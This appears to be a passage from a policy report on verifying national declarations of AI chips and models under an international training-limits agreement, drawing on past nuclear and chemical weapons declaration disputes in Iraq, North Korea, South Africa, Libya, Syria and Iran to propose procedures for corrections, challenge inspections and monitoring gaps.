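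The documents the EU requires are fairly similar to a model entry. Developers must record a model's size, training time and training compute. Those who use the form in the EU's voluntary code of practice also provide evidence that the model is authentic, such as a secure hash, where available. For older models, the European Commission's guidelines allow developers to omit some information about the training data if it is lost or unreasonably hard to recover, as long as they explain the gap.

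The guidelines also suggest a different limit on changes to old models. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. A third is $10^{24}$ FLOP for a model trained with $3 \times 10^{24}$, which is ten times the MIRI draft's cap on post-training, and more than 300 times the cap for a model trained with $10^{26}$. A proportional rule is reasonable for assigning those duties, but in an agreement that limits training, it would allow the most further training for the largest models.

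## Correcting false and incomplete declarations

Someone will eventually find chips or models that a declaration left out, and the parties will have to decide whether the state made a mistake or lied. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have faced this question several times. Iraq admitted its main omission within three months, Syria took almost 13 years, and the North Korean case remains unsettled.

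### Iraq

IAEA inspectors had visited Iraq's research reactors regularly for years and found the declared fuel in place. After the Gulf War, in April 1991, the UN Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare any material usable in nuclear weapons. Iraq replied that it had none beyond the reactor fuel the IAEA already knew about.

In fact, Iraq had spent most of the 1980s trying to enrich uranium, mainly with calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes using very large magnets. A defector described the machines, and American intelligence told inspectors where to look. In late June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment program on 7 July. Inspectors found documents on bomb design in Baghdad that September. In 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, defected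 to Jordan. Iraq then handed over hundreds of thousands of pages and disclosed a 1990 plan to make a bomb from the safeguarded reactor fuel. It submitted what it called a full, final and complete nuclear declaration in 1996.

The IAEA's board found Iraq in breach in July 1991, inspectors dismantled the program, and UN sanctions stayed in place for years. In December 2002, Iraq denied having any banned weapons in a declaration of about 12,000 pages to the UN. The American government dismissed the declaration as another lie and invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and never restarted it. Iraq had also destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, so it couldn't prove they were gone.

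### North Korea

In its initial report of May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and had laboratories date the plutonium on the swabs. Reactor plutonium contains an isotope, plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again. After $t$ years, the ratio of the two is

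$$\frac{\text{americium-241}}{\text{plutonium-241}} = 2^{t/14.3} - 1,$$

or about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, every sample should have given the same date. They gave at least three, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to hold waste from the undeclared work, one of which North Korea had covered with earth. The IAEA demanded a special inspection of both in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board referred it to the Security Council. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the plants but postponed the questions about past plutonium, and it collapsed before anyone answered them. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. American intelligence had suspected that by 1992 North Korea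 had enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

### South Africa

South Africa's declaration, unlike the others, held up under inspection. Its government submitted an initial report in October 1991, and the IAEA sent a team to check that nothing was missing. IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the team compared the declared uranium with what two enrichment plants should have produced, using operating records, transfer records and, from 1980 on, electricity consumption.

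The balance for the pilot plant, which had made the weapons-grade uranium, didn't add up at first. The plant's managers had measured the enriched product carefully, but had no formal program for measuring the depleted uranium left over, because it was worth little. If the measured enrichment of 100 tonnes of depleted uranium is wrong by a hundredth of a percentage point, the balance is off by 10 kilograms of uranium-235.

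The team spent another year examining thousands of records. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that the discrepancy had shrunk enough to make it "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent. Outside estimates left some doubt. Cochran's *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (1993) put the stock at 731 kilograms, give or take 24, and calculated a further inventory difference of about two bombs' worth.

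The check worked partly by luck, because many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s even though the safeguards agreement required it to keep them for only five years. According to a recollection of the episode published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, only those old records made an assessment possible.

South Africa had also built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, which President F. W. de Klerk revealed in March 1993. It had melted down the uranium and returned it to the civilian stock ten days before the agreement took effect, so the inventory was correct but did not reveal the weapons. In 1992, after a tip, the IAEA team had visited an air force range in the Kalahari Desert. It was told that a metal building there was a store and workshop, and it found no evidence of nuclear testing. That was literally true, but the site had two shafts dug for underground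 tests. Officials finished destroying most of the program's documents the day before de Klerk's announcement.

### Libya

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004. It declared 24.7 tonnes of sulfur mustard, 1,390 tonnes of ingredients, 3,563 unfilled bombs and three former factories, according to IDSA's *2011 Libyan Disclosures*, an Indian analysis. OPCW inspectors visited regularly and watched Libya destroy about half of the mustard. In 2011 rebels overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and on 1 November the new authorities reported finding more (OPCW (2011)). They submitted a formal declaration four weeks later.

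In January 2012, inspectors confirmed the newly found mustard and, at Libya's request, examined some artillery shells, which they ruled were also chemical weapons (OPCW (2012)). The final total was 26.3 tonnes of mustard, so Qaddafi had hidden only about 6% of it. *Letter dated 1 February 2018 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres (2018)) records that Libya destroyed the newly found weapons in 2014. Nobody punished the new government for Qaddafi's omission.

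### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of air strikes after a nerve gas attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation destroyed. An OPCW team found gaps in the declaration almost at once, and Syria amended it repeatedly. By November 2023, Syria and the OPCW had held 25 rounds of consultations, and the OPCW still could not consider the declaration accurate and complete, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*.

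After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government opened sites and archives. In May 2026 OPCW inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used at Ghouta (UN News' *Syria*). In June the government added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to its declaration, its foreign minister said (Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). In August the inspectors confirmed that 42 of the bombs had been destroyed.

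The Syrian case was still open in late November 2026. Early that month, inspectors identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). As of January, the OPCW planned to visit more than 100 other suspected sites (United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). Mines and bomb damage make some of these sites dangerous, and Assad's officials hid or destroyed many records.

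### What would expose a false chip declaration

| Evidence | Where it mattered | Closest counterpart for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Physical traces | North Korea | Almost none, since an emptied server room holds no residue that identifies the chips |
| Production records | South Africa | Sales, packaging and memory records, which are good for American designs and poor for Chinese ones |
| Intelligence and defectors | Iraq, and North Korea's waste sites | Satellites for sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and informants for sites of any size |
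| A change of government | Libya and Syria | The same, but nobody can plan for it |

Production records are the most promising of these. South Africa's survived by luck, so an AI agreement should require chip makers, resellers and data-center operators to keep their records from the day talks begin. It should also anticipate that scrapped chips could cause false alarms, as depleted uranium did in South Africa, because companies record what they pay for new chips but often neglect to record the ones they throw away.

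The biggest disadvantage of chip inspections compared with nuclear ones is the lack of physical traces. With swabs, inspectors could contradict North Korea's account of what had happened two years earlier at a building it had declared. The nearest equivalent for chips is probably the model they trained. If a state starts using a model far more capable than its declared training runs could have produced, other states have a reason to ask how it got the model. But a state can keep a model secret, and better training methods could also explain the gap in capability.

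A change of government exposed hidden weapons after 8 years in Libya and 13 in Syria. Most AI chips would be obsolete by then.

### A procedure for corrections and challenges

The MIRI draft's rules for complaints are a starting point. A fuller procedure could work like this:

1. **Correction.** From day 120, when registers are due, until the second 90-day update on day 300, a state may correct its register without penalty if it does so before anyone asks. For each added chip, it gives the serial number, the site, the purchase date and how officials found it. Inspectors visit the larger additions.
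2. **Question.** Another state or the treaty body describes the discrepancy. As in the MIRI draft, the accused state acknowledges it within 36 hours and explains it within five days. Until the question is closed, it may not move chips at the site, and monitors may watch the gates.
3. **Inspection.** If the explanation fails, inspectors go to the site.
4. **Finding.** The treaty body reports that the discrepancy is explained, an error, unresolved or deliberate.
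5. **Consequences.** These increase with the seriousness of the finding, from a corrected entry and extra visits to a halt in chip imports.

Five days is enough time to report what is in a building, but far too little to sort out complicated records. If 1,500 chips disappeared between a Malaysian seller and an Indonesian buyer, officials might need a month to collect the resellers' records. The South African team needed almost two years. The agreement should therefore set a longer deadline for questions about records and keep the five-day deadline for questions about suspected sites.

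Even under the short deadline, a training run could finish before inspectors arrive. If the 36 hours and the five days run consecutively, 1,800 H100s could reach the draft's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP before the inspection is due. Job logs might still reveal the run, and the inspection would stop the cluster from starting another.

An "unresolved" finding needs consequences, because otherwise a state that answers every question vaguely does as well as one that answers honestly. The parties could assume that the missing chips still exist and count them against the state's future imports until it accounts for them. This would reduce what a state gains by hiding chips in a secret data center, although a state that really did send them to a landfill would also lose some imports.

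Mild penalties probably won't change a determined government's mind. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time it had done so to any member, yet Assad's government never declared the weapons that inspectors found in 2026. A ban on chip imports would do more harm, but it would hurt China less every year as Chinese factories improve.

### Can a challenge succeed against a veto?

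Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council approves challenge inspections. Its initial members are the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus. The procedure should work if both agree that a third country is hiding a cluster, but either can block an inspection of itself or an ally. Either can also veto the technical body's decisions, which might include findings against the country casting the veto.

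In one sense the veto changes little, because nobody can force inspectors into a Chinese or American military base, whatever the treaty says. Scher and colleagues also propose that the two countries run their own verification in parallel, so each would still have its satellites and spies, and routine visits to declared sites would continue. The main deterrent to cheating is the threat that the other side will leave the agreement and resume training.

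But a state that vetoes an inspection under the draft is acting within its rights. North Korea, by contrast, broke its safeguards agreement when it shut inspectors out of the two waste sites, so the IAEA's board could refer it to the Security Council without proving what was there.

Other governments would still draw conclusions from a veto, but how much they could learn depends on how often innocent states veto. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that China has a hidden cluster at the site, and that a guilty China would veto an inspection 95% of the time. The veto raises the probability of a hidden cluster to only 32% if an innocent China would veto half the time, for example to protect a weapons laboratory, but to 70% if it would veto just 10% of the time. A rule that discouraged vetoes would therefore make them more informative, because innocent states would save them for their most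 sensitive sites.

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids the problem by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under that rule, a MIRI council with only two members would have nobody left to vote, so it would need members from other countries.

START I's solution may be easier for the United States and China to accept. Each side could have a fixed number of inspections a year, perhaps five, that the other can't block, with managed access to protect secrets. The quota would limit the use of inspections for spying, and a refusal would be a clear breach. The draft already lets the head of the technical body make urgent changes to some limits, and these changes last 30 days before the council has to approve them. An urgent inspection could work the same way,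 since it would be over before the council had to approve it. Under the current draft, though, a challenge against either country would lead to an inspection only if the accused expected to be cleared or feared the other side's reaction to a veto more than the inspection.

### Telling an error from a lie

Honest mistakes are common in chemical weapons declarations, and a chip register will have errors of the same kind. OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2011* (2012) records that 15 of 209 industry inspections raised issues that needed follow-up. Some countries had declared no trade in controlled chemicals although others named them as importers. Inspectors also removed 647 items from the list of weapons abandoned on other countries' territory because they turned out not to be chemical weapons.

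Inspectors can start with the size of a discrepancy. If a state's records are accurate to 1%, a gap of 10% needs a special explanation, while a gap of 0.5% does not. But a small gap can be deliberate, as Libya's 6% gap was. For chips, inspectors should also compare the gap with the number of chips needed for a forbidden run. Under a strict limit, that number may be far smaller than the error in the records.

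The direction of errors in a declaration can often help inspectors tell carelessness from concealment. Careless owners list chips they no longer have as well as omitting chips they do have, while a state that is hiding chips only omits them. If honest errors were equally likely in either direction, the chance that ten independent errors would all be omissions would be 1 in 1,024. In practice, honest errors probably lean towards omission, because people overlook spare servers in a storeroom more easily than they list servers that aren't there. Inspectors could measure the share of omissions at ordinary commercial sites and compare suspicious sites with it.

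The pattern of errors matters for the same reason. Honest errors should turn up mostly among small owners, older chips and recent deliveries. If the missing chips are all new, came through the same two resellers and could together form one cluster, carelessness is a poor explanation. Inspectors should also check whether a state corrects only the errors they have already found. Iraq mostly admitted what inspectors could already prove, but a state that is really looking for its own mistakes will find some that nobody else knew about.

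The last sign is how the state behaves when questioned. Iraq drove its magnets away and North Korea buried a building, while South Africa gave inspectors more records than its agreement required. But conduct can mislead in both directions. South Africa was cooperating with inspectors the same week it destroyed its weapons documents, and Iraq was evasive in the 1990s and early 2000s, after its nuclear program had ended. A company may also refuse to open its logs because they contain customers' data. Inspectors should give more weight to the destruction of evidence than to slowness or rudeness.

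### How generous to be

The main argument for treating corrections leniently is that the parties care more about locating the chips than about punishing anyone. An official who discovers 3,000 unlisted chips in a ministry's basement will report them if the state only has to amend its register, but may keep quiet if reporting them means sanctions. South African officials later said they had kept their abandoned bombs secret partly because they feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq at the time. Leniency also gives new governments a reason to disclose what their predecessors hid. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported that the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026 as a reward for cooperation.

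Iraq's experience in 2003 also supports treating corrections generously. A government gains little by finally telling the truth if it expects others to treat every correction as proof of bad faith.

The argument against allowing corrections without penalty is that it can encourage states to hide chips. If a state can wait until inspectors ask about a site and then add it to the register without penalty, it loses nothing by leaving the site out at first, so it might as well hide every cluster and declare only the ones that somebody finds. Late corrections also make the baseline less reliable. A state could buy new chips abroad and avoid explaining where they came from by claiming to have found them in a storeroom. It could also pass off a forbidden new model as a lawful old one by adding it to the register late.

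The parties can avoid most of this by forgiving only corrections that a state makes before it is questioned. However, a state may learn through a spy or a leak that a question is coming and correct its register just beforehand. Accusers could guard against this by giving the treaty body a hash commitment to each suspicion when they form it. If a state then claimed to have just discovered a cluster that a rival had already named in a sealed suspicion, the rival could open the commitment and dispute that the correction was unprompted. The parties would have to limit the number of sealed suspicions, because otherwise each side would submit one for every warehouse in the other's country.

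The rules for late declarations should also differ between chips and models. A chip declared late can be accepted without penalty if its serial number and sales records show that it was in the country on the reference date. A model declared late shouldn't be added to the list of lawful older models unless its developer had published its hash before the cut-off, even if the omission was an honest mistake. Like an amnesty for smuggled chips, these rules will let some cheats go unpunished.

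### When inspections stop

Inspectors can lose track of what a state holds even after establishing a correct and complete baseline. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iran's nuclear sites almost daily. They had calculated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. They also knew of several tonnes of less enriched material. On 13 June, Israel began a bombing campaign that the United States later joined. Inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that day. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

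The IAEA regained some access at first. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to the Bushehr power plant, the Tehran Research Reactor and three other facilities in Tehran, and were on their way to another site at Isfahan. The five facilities they had visited were undamaged. Parts of the Isfahan site had been bombed, but Iran had not yet let inspectors into any of the places damaged in the war, where they had lost track of the uranium. Iran also withheld the special report that its safeguards agreement requires after an attack, which covers the location and condition of its nuclear material.

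A second war began in February 2026. In September, inspectors visited Bushehr again but no other key facility, and the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. The agency reported on 13 November that it could not verify the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. It was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted nothing, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in June that most people believed the highly enriched stock was still near Isfahan, but nobody had checked. He has proposed that inspectors return gradually, but Iran refuses to resume regular monitoring while it is under threat of attack.

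A chip register would become unreliable much faster than a uranium inventory. If inspectors returned to Iran and found all the uranium, they could weigh and sample it and largely restore the old inventory. Inspectors who returned to the invented data center at Port Ellery after 17 months might find all 4,096 chips in place, with the right serial numbers, and still not know what the chips had done. By the draft's assumptions, the chips could have completed about 180 runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP in that time. Larger sites could complete one such run during a gap of about a day.

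Negotiators should agree in advance what happens when monitoring fails. Cameras and power meters should keep recording on batteries, and copies of the register, chip fingerprints and seal numbers should be stored outside the country. If inspectors have to leave, the state should keep its own log of every chip it moves and send a new register within days of their return. Inspectors would then go first to the largest clusters, recount the chips from scratch and ask for job logs covering the gap in monitoring. They should treat any model that appears after the gap as new unless its hash is already on file.

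The Iranian case also counts against the MIRI plan to concentrate chips where rivals could destroy them in a crisis. Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using inspectors' legal authority as cover for strikes, and it responded to the bombing by closing the bombed sites to inspectors. If a country declared 2 million chips and a strike destroyed 1.5 million, inspectors might lose track of the other 500,000, which is more than most states could have hidden at the start.

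India and Pakistan took the opposite approach. In 1988 they signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. A similar promise for declared data centers would give states a reason to list them and to let inspectors back in after a crisis. But it would also remove the threat that Scher and colleagues rely on, and a state might list its most dangerous cluster to protect it.
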